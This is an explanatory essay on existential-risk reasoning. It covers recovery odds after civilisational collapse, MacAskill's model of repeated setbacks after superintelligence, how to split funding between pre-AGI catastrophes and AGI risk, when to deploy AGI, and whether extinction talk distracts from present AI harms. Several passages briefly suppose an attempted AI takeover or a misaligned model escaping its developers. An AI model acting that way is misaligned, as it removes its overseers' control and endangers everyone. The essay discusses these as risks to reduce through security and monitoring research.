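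Surviving a catastrophe is easier than rebuilding civilisation afterwards. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, Rodriguez (2022) notes that farming began independently in several places after the last ice age, so it would probably begin again. The industrial revolution happened only once, and historians disagree about how much luck it required. Some think the Roman Empire and Song-dynasty China came close to industrialising. Survivors would have advantages that the Romans lacked, such as textbooks and engines to take apart.

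She estimates that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years in the best case, and 1,000 to 33,000 years on more pessimistic assumptions. She puts the natural risk of extinction at 1 in 870,000 a year, which adds up to only a few per cent even over the longest period. From this she gets a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery.

That range is probably too high, because it accounts for only one way to fail, natural extinction. Survivors might instead remain poor indefinitely, or rebuild their weapons and destroy themselves. Rodriguez published the research as an outdated draft and noted that she now thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely. Her main reason was that extreme global warming could make farming much harder, and temperatures wouldn't return to today's levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

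The philosopher William MacAskill also thinks of a collapse mostly as a delay. If civilisation fell back to pre-industrial technology, he would expect the delay to last thousands of years. He puts the chance of eventually regaining today's technology at well over 95%, even after a catastrophe that killed 99.9% of people. But in the notes to his book *What We Owe the Future*, he lowers his estimate to below 90% for a world that has used up its easily accessible fossil fuels.

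### Fewer resources each time

Sasha Cooper, who has built several models of repeated collapse, objects that regaining today's technology isn't enough, because humanity will be fairly safe only once it has settled other stars, and each collapse makes that harder. Cooper imagines a civilisation that lives on apples from a very tall tree. People pick the lowest apples first, so after a collapse their successors need longer ladders for the same amount of food. Our successors would likewise find less coal and oil near the surface, and much of our phosphorus would be at the bottom of the sea.

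Suppose a civilisation has a yearly risk x of destroying itself and needs N years to reach the stars. Its chance of getting there is (1 − x)^N. Cooper assumes that after each collapse, scarcer resources multiply N by a factor called friction.

In one of Cooper's examples, x is 0.1% and N is 120 years, counted from the first nuclear bombs in 1945. About 40 of those years remain, which gives us a 96% chance of success. With a friction of 4, the next civilisation would need 480 years and have a 62% chance. With a friction of 16, it would need 1,920 years and have a 15% chance, so the collapse would have reduced humanity's prospects by about 84%, which is nearly as bad as extinction.

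Rodriguez and the researcher Carl Shulman have suggested that our successors might have it as easy as we did, because we would leave so much refined material behind. Cooper thinks this advantage would be small and wouldn't last. Metal rusts, and recycling wastes some of it. If each round of recycling lost 5% of the metal, about half would be gone after 13 rounds.

An earlier set of Cooper's models represents civilisation as moving through stages, from bare survival to industry, then to a "time of perils" like our own, and finally to other planets and stars. The user chooses the chance of moving from each stage to the others. In the simplest model those chances never change, while in others they get worse with each collapse. One early set of Cooper's guesses gave a 52% chance of reaching the stars from our current state and a 23% chance from a pre-industrial state, so by that measure falling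 that far would be 56% as bad as extinction. In these models, even a depression that delayed progress by ten years would add about two percentage points to the chance of a collapse before people settled other planets, assuming a 0.2% yearly risk of collapse.

These models are useful for showing that recovery and long-term success are different things, but friction is very hard to estimate. Cooper doubts anyone can do it even to within a factor of ten, and raising friction from 4 to 16 turns a serious loss into a nearly total one. Cooper also says the argument is irrelevant if AGI arrives within about a decade and then either kills everyone or solves our other problems.

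For AGI, scarcity would mainly lower r. If r were 60% instead of 95%, the lifetime risk of AGI doom in the earlier example would fall to 28.8%, but total existential risk would rise to 32.8%, because civilisation would permanently fail to recover in 4% of futures. But AGI probably requires less than settling other stars, so people might well reach it again even if Cooper is right about the stars.

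### Setbacks after superintelligence

MacAskill worries most about setbacks that happen after people have survived the arrival of superintelligence, and in December 2025 he published a model of such catastrophes. Rival powers with superintelligent AI might fight a nuclear war, for example, or people might defeat an attempted AI takeover but lose most of the world's power grids. If such a catastrophe threw civilisation back a century or more, people would have to develop advanced AI again and face the same dangers. He calls the extra danger "Sisyphus risk", after the man in Greek myth who had to keep pushing a boulder up the same hill.

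Let p be the probability of an existential catastrophe from any cause during the first attempt, and q the probability of a setback if people survive it. If they always recover, and the second attempt is as dangerous as the first,

total existential risk = p + (1 − p) × q × p

MacAskill applies this to Toby Ord's estimate of about 17% for all causes. If q is 10%, the second attempt adds 83% × 10% × 17%, or about 1.4 percentage points, and the total rises to 18.4%.

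He also allows for any number of setbacks. The eventual risk E then equals p + (1 − p)qE, which rearranges to

E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q)

With the same figures E is 18.5%, hardly different from the total with one setback. If q were 50%, it would be 29%.

The effect is larger for dangers that rarely kill everyone. Ord gives nuclear war a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe directly. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that a nuclear war after AGI causes a setback, and a 10% chance that the second attempt at AGI ends in existential catastrophe. This would add 0.5 percentage points, raising the existential risk from nuclear war sixfold, to 0.6%.

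One can reasonably doubt that a world with friendly superintelligence could fall so far. MacAskill replies that several competing governments might each control such a system, and that protecting everyone against engineered diseases could take a long time even with its help. One reader still thought 10% was too high for q, because robots can't catch diseases and a few surviving machines could preserve the expertise of almost every profession. That seems a strong reason to expect a quick recovery if the machines survive, but it doesn't apply to a setback before AGI, when no such machines would exist.

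His formula doesn't apply directly to a setback before AGI. In his model people have already survived AGI once, so a setback makes them face that danger again. A setback before AGI only delays their first encounter with AGI, and it adds to the risk of AGI doom only if it makes AGI more dangerous. But it also makes people repeat dangers they have already survived, such as those of the decades when they have nuclear weapons but not yet AGI.

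MacAskill's arguments about whether people would recover, and whether they would handle AI better or worse the next time, are relevant to both kinds of setback.

### Whether AGI would be safer the second time

In the example with a 10% chance of a setback, d2 has only a modest effect on today's estimate of lifetime risk. Raising d2 from 30% to 60% would raise the estimate from 29.9% to 32.7%, and lowering d2 to 10% would reduce it to about 28%. For people living after the setback, though, d2 would be almost all of the risk.

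Lost knowledge could make the second attempt at AGI more dangerous. Most AI safety research exists only on computers, and some solid-state drives start to lose data after a few years without power. Hard drives last longer, but their moving parts wear out. A small number of researchers hold much of the practical skill, and most of them would die in a catastrophe that killed 90% or more of the population.

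Some of MacAskill's readers were more hopeful about this. Copying files is so cheap that people could keep moving them to new machines, unless the collapse stopped them from making any. The most important ideas might also fit into a small book. Historians and investors would have strong reasons to recover whatever they could from the earlier, richer civilisation, including its old hard drives.

Preserving knowledge about AI isn't always good for safety. If the survivors knew how to build powerful AI but had lost the research on controlling it, they would be worse off than if they had lost both. They would also know that AI had once been worth enormous sums, so their companies might invest in it much earlier than ours did. But some current safety methods closely resemble the methods that make AI capable, so anyone who rediscovered one might soon rediscover the other.

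A setback before AGI would destroy less progress on AI safety than one afterwards. Nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so the survivors would lose only a partial solution.

The new civilisation's institutions and values could matter more than its archives. MacAskill expects it to be worse than ours, because today's world is unusually liberal and democratic by historical standards. He admits that others have disputed this and that his case isn't very strong. A poor and frightened world might accept harsher governments, which might keep their AI projects secret. But the survivors could also decide to build powerful AI much more slowly, particularly if AI had caused the disaster.

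It is unclear how much survivors would learn from remembering the disaster. MacAskill doubts that the 1918 influenza pandemic made people any better prepared for COVID-19. One reader disagreed, and thought that earlier pandemics had improved the response to COVID-19, including the rapid development of vaccines. Only about a century separated the 1918 pandemic from COVID-19, whereas recovery from a collapse could take thousands of years. The survivors of a nuclear war would also have learned mainly about nuclear weapons.

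The risk from a second attempt at AGI also depends on whether our civilisation is handling AI unusually well or badly. If it is doing unusually well, the second attempt will probably go worse, just as a golfer who has just played her best round will probably play a worse one next. MacAskill thinks society is on course to manage AI unusually well, although he calls this a low bar, so he expects a second attempt to be more dangerous. In one of his examples, the existential risk from AI is 5% the first time and 20% the second. A 10% chance of a setback after AGI then adds about two percentage points of risk, which is 40% of the original risk.

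The same reasoning should make some pessimists more hopeful about a second attempt. Someone who puts d at 80% because today's companies and governments seem exceptionally reckless should expect different people to do better. But someone whose 80% comes from thinking superintelligence is almost impossible to control has no reason to be more hopeful, since controlling it would be just as hard in the year 4000.

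### What people would learn by surviving AGI

A commenter named Simon made the important objection to MacAskill's model that people who repeat something risky don't always face the risk afresh. He is probably the philosopher Simon Goldstein, a visiting scholar at Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill presented the work.

Suppose a coin is tossed repeatedly and tails means doom. If the coin is fair and the first toss comes up heads, the second toss is as dangerous as the first. But if the coin has either two heads or two tails, and nobody knows which, a first toss of heads proves that every later toss is safe. In both cases, a careful observer would put the chance of doom on the first toss at 50%. The commenter calls the first kind of risk "chancy" and the second "merely uncertain".

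Our uncertainty about alignment might only be about whether a method works, for example whether developers can make any AI safe by training it on enough data. If the method worked once, it would work again after a collapse, provided that people rediscovered it. The second attempt in MacAskill's formula would then add no risk from misaligned AI.

Most dangers are probably a mixture of the two. The forecaster who learned from an AI disaster in an earlier example thought there was a 40% chance that alignment was hard, with a 60% risk of doom, and a 60% chance that it was easy, with a 10% risk. Her overall estimate was 30%. If humanity survives AGI, she should lower the probability that alignment is hard to

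(0.4 × 0.4) / (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.16 / 0.70 ≈ 23%

Her estimate for a second encounter with AGI is then 23% × 60% + 77% × 10%, or about 21%. If there is a 10% chance of a setback after AGI, the second encounter adds 1.5 percentage points to her lifetime estimate. It would add 2.1 points if the 30% were entirely a matter of chance.

MacAskill accepted the objection. He added that engineered pandemics seem more like the fair coin, so the danger from them would shrink less after people had survived once. This is plausible, because a pandemic can depend on whether one person decides to release a virus, and surviving one century doesn't prove that nobody will do it in the next.

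Even for alignment, survival would be better evidence about the technical problem than about the people working on it. If humanity had survived only because one laboratory happened to be careful, a civilisation that rebuilt centuries later couldn't count on having another like it.

A setback before AGI would provide no such evidence. If a war destroyed the laboratories in 2035, nobody would have learned whether they could control AGI, so the forecaster should still think there was a 40% chance that alignment was hard. Her d2 would stay at 30% unless the war had changed something else, such as how much people knew or how well they cooperated. The exception is a setback caused by misaligned AI, which would be a very destructive warning shot.

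If the setback comes before AGI, whether the risk is chancy or merely uncertain therefore affects which futures end in doom, but not how many. If the risk is merely uncertain, AGI still kills everyone after the rebuilding in any future where it would have done so in 2040. If the risk is chancy, some of those futures turn out well the second time, and about as many that would have gone well turn out badly.

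## How to divide money and effort between the two dangers

A government or charity that wants to lower total existential risk has to divide its money between AGI risk and the catastrophes that might come first. The best split depends on the size of each risk and on how much of it a given sum can remove.

### What one percentage point is worth

Let c now be the chance of an existential catastrophe before AGI, including one caused by weaker AI, and let d again be the conditional risk of AGI doom. If people will build AGI unless such a catastrophe stops them, the probability that humanity avoids both is

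survival = (1 − c) × (1 − d)

Cutting c, the chance of the earlier catastrophe, by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by 1 − d points, where d is the chance that AGI destroys a world that avoids that catastrophe. The gain is 0.9 points if d is 10%, but only 0.1 if d is 90%. In 1,000 possible futures, a one-point cut in c saves ten from the earlier catastrophe, but if d is 90%, AGI then destroys nine of those ten.

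Cutting d by one percentage point likewise gains 1 − c points. If c is 5%, the gain is 0.95 points, because one future in twenty ends before AGI arrives.

Cutting the larger risk does more good than cutting the smaller one by the same number of percentage points. If c is 5% and d is 30%, a one-point cut to d does 36% more good than a one-point cut to c. If d is 10%, it does only 6% more. The difference matters most to extreme pessimists, because if d is 90%, a one-point cut to d does nine and a half times as much good.

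The size of a risk matters much more if the same effort would cut either risk by the same proportion. Halving d from 30% to 15% raises the chance of survival by 14.25 percentage points, while halving c from 5% to 2.5% raises it by only 1.75.

Weaker AI also accounts for only part of c. If it accounts for one of the five points, eliminating that risk would gain 0.7 points, the same as lowering d from 30% to about 29.3%. This leaves out any harm weaker AI does by making AGI more dangerous, for instance by fuelling an arms race.

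### How cost can reverse the ranking

People who compare causes usually ask how large, tractable and neglected a problem is. A problem is tractable if extra work on it would achieve a lot, and neglected if few people are working on it. Neglect matters because the first people to work on a problem can usually do the easiest and most useful things.

Suppose cutting c by one point costs $1 billion and cutting d by one point costs $2 billion (both figures are invented). With c at 5% and d at 30%, each billion spent on earlier catastrophes raises the chance of survival by 0.7 points, and each billion spent on AGI raises it by 0.475, so the money does more good when spent on the smaller risk. Spending on AGI would do more good only if cutting d by a point cost less than about 1.36 times as much as cutting c by a point.

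Costs also rise as people finish the easy work, which is a reason to split the money. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a funder has $3 billion. The first billion spent on earlier catastrophes cuts c by 0.5 points, the second by 0.25 and the third by 0.125. The first billion spent on AGI cuts d by 0.6 points, the second by 0.4 and the third by 0.3.

| Spent on AGI | Spent on earlier catastrophes | Chance of survival | Gain over spending nothing |
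|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $0 | 67.7% | 1.24 points |
| $2 billion | $1 billion | 67.8% | 1.31 points |
| $1 billion | $2 billion | 67.6% | 1.10 points |
| $0 | $3 billion | 67.1% | 0.61 points |

The best plan spends two-thirds of the money on AGI risk, but spending all of it there is nearly as good. In practice, a funder's guesses about costs would be far too rough to tell these two plans apart, though they might be good enough to rule out the last plan.

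### How people split a budget

People tend to be bad at this kind of problem. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked 2,072 American adults to imagine running an organisation that protects humanity from extinction. Each participant divided a $100 million budget among three independent disasters, and did this for six different sets. They knew how likely each disaster was and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce its probability.

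Elga and colleagues define "complacency" as the chance of surviving a disaster divided by how much spending can raise that chance. Disasters with lower complacency should get more money. For example, raising the chance of surviving one disaster from 4% to 9% is better than raising the chance of surviving another from 40% to 80%. The first gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both (9% × 40%), while the second gives 3.2% (4% × 80%).

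Participants divided the money too evenly. They gave more to disasters that money could easily reduce, but paid too little attention to how likely each disaster was. When the researchers fitted a simple rule to their choices, the weight on the chance of survival was only about a quarter of its correct value, while the weight on how much money could achieve was about four-fifths of its correct value.

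Describing the problem in terms of avoiding disasters instead of suffering them didn't help. Nor did telling people how many times more likely they would be to avoid each disaster if they spent the whole budget on it. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, so that nobody has to combine the probabilities in their head.

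One reader replied that the effect is small when every risk is low, and Elga agreed. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one danger and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small improvement in the first is worth only 10% more than the same improvement in the second. At these levels, a funder can add up the percentage points of risk that each project removes. The experiment used much deadlier disasters, and in one example humanity began with less than a 0.1% chance of surviving all three.

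But people also make mistakes when the risks are low. *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes a game of 100 rounds in which players faced a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of losing all their winnings and having to stop. They could pay a fixed price to halve the risk in any round. Halving a 10% risk removes four times as many percentage points as halving a 2.5% risk, but players spent too much on the small risks and too little on the large ones.

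Neither experiment shows that governments or large charities make the same mistakes. The participants in the first were members of the public spending imaginary money, and Elga and colleagues want to repeat it with policymakers. The researchers also assumed that every dollar spent on a disaster does as much good as the one before, which they admit is unrealistic.

### When the earlier disaster isn't permanent

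Preventing a disaster that civilisation would recover from usually lowers existential risk much less than making AGI safer does. In an earlier example, there was a 10% chance of a setback before AGI, a 95% chance of recovering from it, and a 30% risk of doom whenever people built AGI. Cutting the chance of the setback by one percentage point would lower total existential risk by only 0.035 points, because civilisation would usually recover and face the risk from AGI anyway. Cutting the risk from the first attempt at AGI by one point would lower the total by 0.9 points. But if the second attempt had a 60% risk of doom, cutting the chance of the setback by one point would lower the total by 0.32 points, about nine times as much as when the risk was 30%.

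MacAskill made a similar comparison for setbacks after AGI, using his model in which survivors face the same dangers again. Here p is the existential risk on each attempt, and q is the chance of a setback if people survive. The table shows the value of a one-point cut in p as a multiple of the value of a one-point cut in q.

| Existential risk on each attempt (p) | q = 10% | q = 50% | q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
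| 5% | 18.9 | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 4.8 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

Each figure is (1 − q) / (p(1 − p)). Preventing setbacks is worth relatively little when p is very low, because the next attempt would probably go well, and when p is very high, because few futures last long enough to have a setback. Setbacks are the better target only when they are very likely, though a funder could still prefer to work on less likely setbacks if they were much cheaper to prevent.

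### Why a dangerous future makes each cut worth less

All these calculations treat survival as equally valuable however dangerous the following centuries are. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) shows how much this can matter by re-examining a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagined spending $250 billion to remove 1% of the risk of extinction from biological disasters, and assumed that without extinction ten billion people would live on earth for the next million years. In one of their models, the programme cost only $18 to $50 per year of life saved.

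Thorstad added the risk of extinction from all other causes, and assumed that the programme would reduce biological risk only in the present century. If the overall risk is 20% a century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000 per year of life. At that level of risk, preventing extinction now would add only about five centuries of human life on average, not ten thousand. If the risk is 1% a century, the cost is $1,800 to $5,000. He puts the cost of the best global health charities at about $100 per year of life.

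A high existential risk can weaken the case for spending money to reduce it. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* shows that if the risk is the same every century, lowering this century's risk by the same absolute amount is worth a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%. He calls this a "dialectical flip" because people often cite a high existential risk as a reason to spend more on reducing it.

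The main exception is what Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the danger is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. People who worry about superintelligence often believe something like this, because they expect a safe superintelligence to protect humanity from everything else. Thorstad doubts that the hypothesis has enough support.

His argument matters a lot to someone choosing between existential risk and malaria, but much less to someone choosing between earlier catastrophes and AGI. If later centuries are dangerous, surviving either one is worth less, and the comparison between them stays roughly the same.

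### If only people alive now count

A government could justify spending far more on these dangers without considering the distant future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the usual methods American agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the average American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe within the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

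"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes? Longtermism's Limited Role" proposes a ten-year programme costing less than $400 billion and estimates that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. This would save 181,500 American lives on average. Valuing each life at $7 million, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, makes the benefit worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting by 7% a year for ten years. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans who are already alive, which exceeds the programme's cost even without counting the benefit to anyone else.

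The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the programme would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That is plausible but still a guess. If the true reduction were below about 0.08 points, the benefits to living Americans wouldn't cover the cost. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

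The comparison also changes if we count only people alive today. By Ord's estimates, AI is a hundred times as large an existential risk as nuclear war, but he puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%. If such a war would kill five people in nine and an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, the average person's risk of dying is 2.8% from the war and 10% from AI, which makes AI less than four times as dangerous by this measure.

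Preventing disasters from weaker AI systems would deserve a larger share of the money if only living people counted, because those disasters would probably leave survivors. The same is true to a lesser extent if few people will be born in future. Thorstad cites demographic projections in which falling birth rates limit the number of people yet to be born to 20 or 30 billion. Extinction would then eliminate at most about 38 billion present and future lives, fewer than eight times as many as a war that killed five billion.

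### What each danger costs to work on

Some dangers can absorb much more money than others. Shulman and Thornley itemise about $320 billion in costs over the decade, roughly $300 billion of it for biological threats. One system for spotting new diseases in waterways and sewage would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion each for nuclear war and for AI safety and governance, even though AI is the largest of the three risks in the estimates they use. AI safety research mostly needs skilled people and computers, so a few billion dollars could pay for a lot of it.

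Government spending has been similarly lopsided. In its 2023 budget, the Biden administration asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for biological threats, while a National Science Foundation programme offered $20 million in grants for AI safety research. The first figure was only a request, and the second leaves out research by AI companies and charities. The figures suggest that government badly neglected AI safety in 2023, but they are a poor guide to how neglected it is in 2026.

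Most of the money for biological risks would also help against natural diseases, so not all of it counts as spending on near-term AI hazards. A large budget for one danger can also leave parts of the work underfunded. Ord recommends raising the budget of the body that oversees the Biological Weapons Convention to $80 million a year, more than fifty times the $1.4 million it once had.

### Whether to delay AGI

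People can also reduce the risk from AGI by taking longer to build it, though they remain exposed to other dangers while they wait. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares the two effects using Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk builds up for as long as people remain in a vulnerable situation. Examples are the risk of an asteroid strike and the risk of nuclear war while countries have nuclear weapons. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as building the first superintelligence, so it doesn't grow with time in the same way.

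McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that researchers would need about 50 years to make it safe. If they made steady progress, each year's delay would cut the risk by about one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates, he puts the total state risk at 0.003% a year, about 300 times smaller than that yearly reduction.

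The step risks from other new technologies, such as engineered viruses, are a closer comparison. McAleese puts these at about 8% over the century, similar to Ord's figure for AI. Spread evenly, that is 0.08 percentage points a year, still far less than the one point that a year of safety research might remove. On these figures, a delay of several years looks worthwhile, but a delay of centuries doesn't, because safety research would eventually run out of easy gains while the other technologies remained dangerous.

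His estimate of one point a year is very uncertain because it comes from two guesses. The risk might fall faster now, because researchers can study much more capable models, or hardly at all if nobody has found the right approach. The other risks may also vary from year to year. If AI that can design new viruses arrives in the next few years, waiting through those years could be unusually dangerous.

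Some people would build superintelligence sooner so that it could protect humanity from the other technologies, but McAleese objects that this would leave less time to make it safe. He prefers Bostrom's "differential technological development", slowing down the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, a government could restrict AI tools for designing viruses while paying for better vaccines and faster detection. The countries involved would have to cooperate, which a war or severe tension could make impossible.

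OpenAI put deliberate delay into practice in September, when it paused the training of its most advanced models. But short pauses can't achieve much by themselves. At McAleese's rate, a six-week pause across the whole industry would lower the risk from AGI by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A pause by one company would probably do less, because its competitors would keep going.

### When to stop waiting

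*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* provides a rule for how long to wait. Let R be the risk of launching a superintelligence now, g the fraction of that risk that safety work removes each year, and h the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity first. People should launch when a year's gain in safety, gR, has fallen to the year's loss from waiting, h(1 − R), which happens when

R = h / (g + h)

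If g is 10% and h is 0.1%, people should wait until the risk has fallen to about 1%. If the risk starts at 30%, that would take more than 30 years.

A single government might launch much sooner, because it cares most about its own survival. If it thought it had a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a nuclear war, it would accept a risk of about 9% and wait about 12 years. The model's author points out that publishing a new safety technique could therefore backfire, by making a superintelligence safe enough for that government to launch but not safe enough for humanity as a whole. This would be a problem only if the government would otherwise have waited long enough for somebody more careful to launch first.

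The rule also shows how work on one danger can help with the other. If governments made nuclear war and pandemics less likely, h would fall, and people could take more time to make AGI safe.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

The best time to launch is much earlier if the aim is to help people who are already alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching immediately would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, which is more than 40.

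This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

When Bostrom accounts for safety research, he usually recommends some delay. He expects this research to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI but before they release it widely, because researchers could then test the real system and use it in their work. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". MIRI, by contrast, wants the world to stop before anyone builds such a system.

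In Bostrom's model, near-term AI hazards shorten the best pause because they make waiting more dangerous. But even doubling the death rate would shorten it only modestly.

Bostrom's plan is faster than McAleese's mainly because he counts ordinary deaths. A life expectancy of 40 years means a yearly risk of death of about 2.5%, while the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI is only about 0.07% by Ord's figures. Using 2.5% for h in the previous formula, with g still at 10%, raises the acceptable risk from AGI to 20%. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is could still disagree about how long to wait if one of them gives great weight to future generations.

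One reader objected that the simplest calculation in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* would also justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, which suggests that average life expectancy is a poor guide to such decisions. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom himself, in a note introducing an online version of the paper, emphasises that he left out the aim of minimising existential risk and that the best timing overall would also depend on other factors. His figures therefore can't show how quickly humanity should build superintelligence if it also cares about people who haven't been born.

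### Work that reduces both dangers

Some projects could lower both c and d, such as a treaty that settles a dispute between great powers. If the treaty cut c from 5% to 4.8% and d from 30% to 29.5%, it would raise the chance of survival by about 0.6 percentage points. Roughly three-quarters of that gain would come from safer AGI, so counting only the treaty's effect on nuclear war would miss most of its value.

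Shulman and Thornley recommend that governments commit to keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. This would protect people from mistakes by today's models and might also deny a more capable system an easy way to do enormous damage. Early detection of new diseases would help against a terrorist who used a chatbot, and perhaps against a hostile AGI. These defences would probably be much less effective against a superintelligence.

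Better security at AI companies could also help with both dangers, because it would make it harder for criminals to steal a model that can design weapons and for a misaligned model to escape. Research on monitoring AI could catch dangerous behaviour in current systems and help researchers learn to monitor stronger ones. Research that only makes AI more obedient is a less reliable way to reduce both dangers, because it doesn't prevent misuse.

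Other projects mainly help with one danger. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments could pay for refuges where people could survive a catastrophe and later help rebuild civilisation. These could be valuable after a pandemic or nuclear war, but they would do little against a hostile superintelligence.

A project that reduces only one of the dangers can be a better use of money than one that reduces both. If the treaty cost as much as a research programme that cut d by a full point, the research would be better, because it would raise the chance of survival by 0.95 points, while the treaty would raise it by 0.6.

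## Whether concern about one danger takes attention from the other

Legislators, journalists and researchers have limited time and money. Some critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does through biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs. Some people who fear superintelligence complain that attention to everyday harms takes up time governments need to prepare for something far worse.

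### The distraction argument

The best-known version of this argument is a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*. Its editors wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted by the philosopher Huw Price in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, 2023). They thought the image of an all-powerful machine encouraged investment in AI companies, weakened the case for regulating them, and let a small group of technology executives dominate the debate.

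*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay from the same year by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, explains more fully why attention is scarce. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what to worry about. The essay draws a comparison with asteroids. One could wipe us out, but we spend little on deflecting them because other problems are more pressing. Richards and colleagues deny that existential risk from AI belongs beside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as a global priority, but they don't want research on it to stop.

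El Louadi doubts that AI has the abilities that the case for doom requires, and calls that case an "ideological distraction" from the growing power of a few companies. He thinks it diverts money and policy attention, and lets those companies pose as the only ones who can keep AI safe. He also thinks it leads the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

The argument needs all of these claims to be true:

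- People have limited attention for the dangers of AI.
- Talk of extinction draws some of that attention away from present harms.
- As a result, people leave present harms untreated that they would otherwise have dealt with.

One person has limited attention on any one day, but the public's total attention to AI isn't fixed. Someone who had never thought about AI might read a headline about extinction and then become interested in biased algorithms too.

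The argument also depends on extinction being very unlikely, as Richards and colleagues believe it is. If AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone, it would make sense to shift some attention to that danger even if that left less for present harms.

### What frightening headlines do to people's worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the second claim on members of the public in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The experiments had 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants, all American except 1,500 British people in the second. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of, how likely various outcomes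 were, and how much those outcomes would matter.

The stories about extinction made people more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase could easily be chance.

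In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were testing dozens of hypotheses, which makes flukes likely, and after they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, the estimate was instead a rise of 0.11 points, which was also consistent with no effect.

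Participants in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an online commentary, points out that Hoes dismissed the existential danger as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results. She is therefore unlikely to have designed the study to defend people who worry about that danger.

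This is good evidence that a few alarming stories don't make people stop caring about bias or unemployment, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of such stories. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, whereas legislators have limited time and must choose which to work on. Hoes made a more cautious claim than the paper's title when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

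The experiments also didn't test whether fear of superintelligence makes people neglect the near-term hazards most likely to kill billions. Among immediate harms, participants worried most about those such as misinformation and job losses, not engineered viruses.

### A philosophical analysis

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, divide the distraction argument into four claims about talk of existential risk: that it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each claimed effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

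They find at least one weak step in each argument. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but so were tobacco and energy executives in debates about their own industries, and they usually played down the risks. Companies also have to respond to present harms that embarrass them, as Google did when it took an image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

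Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported", though they accept there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this won't help.

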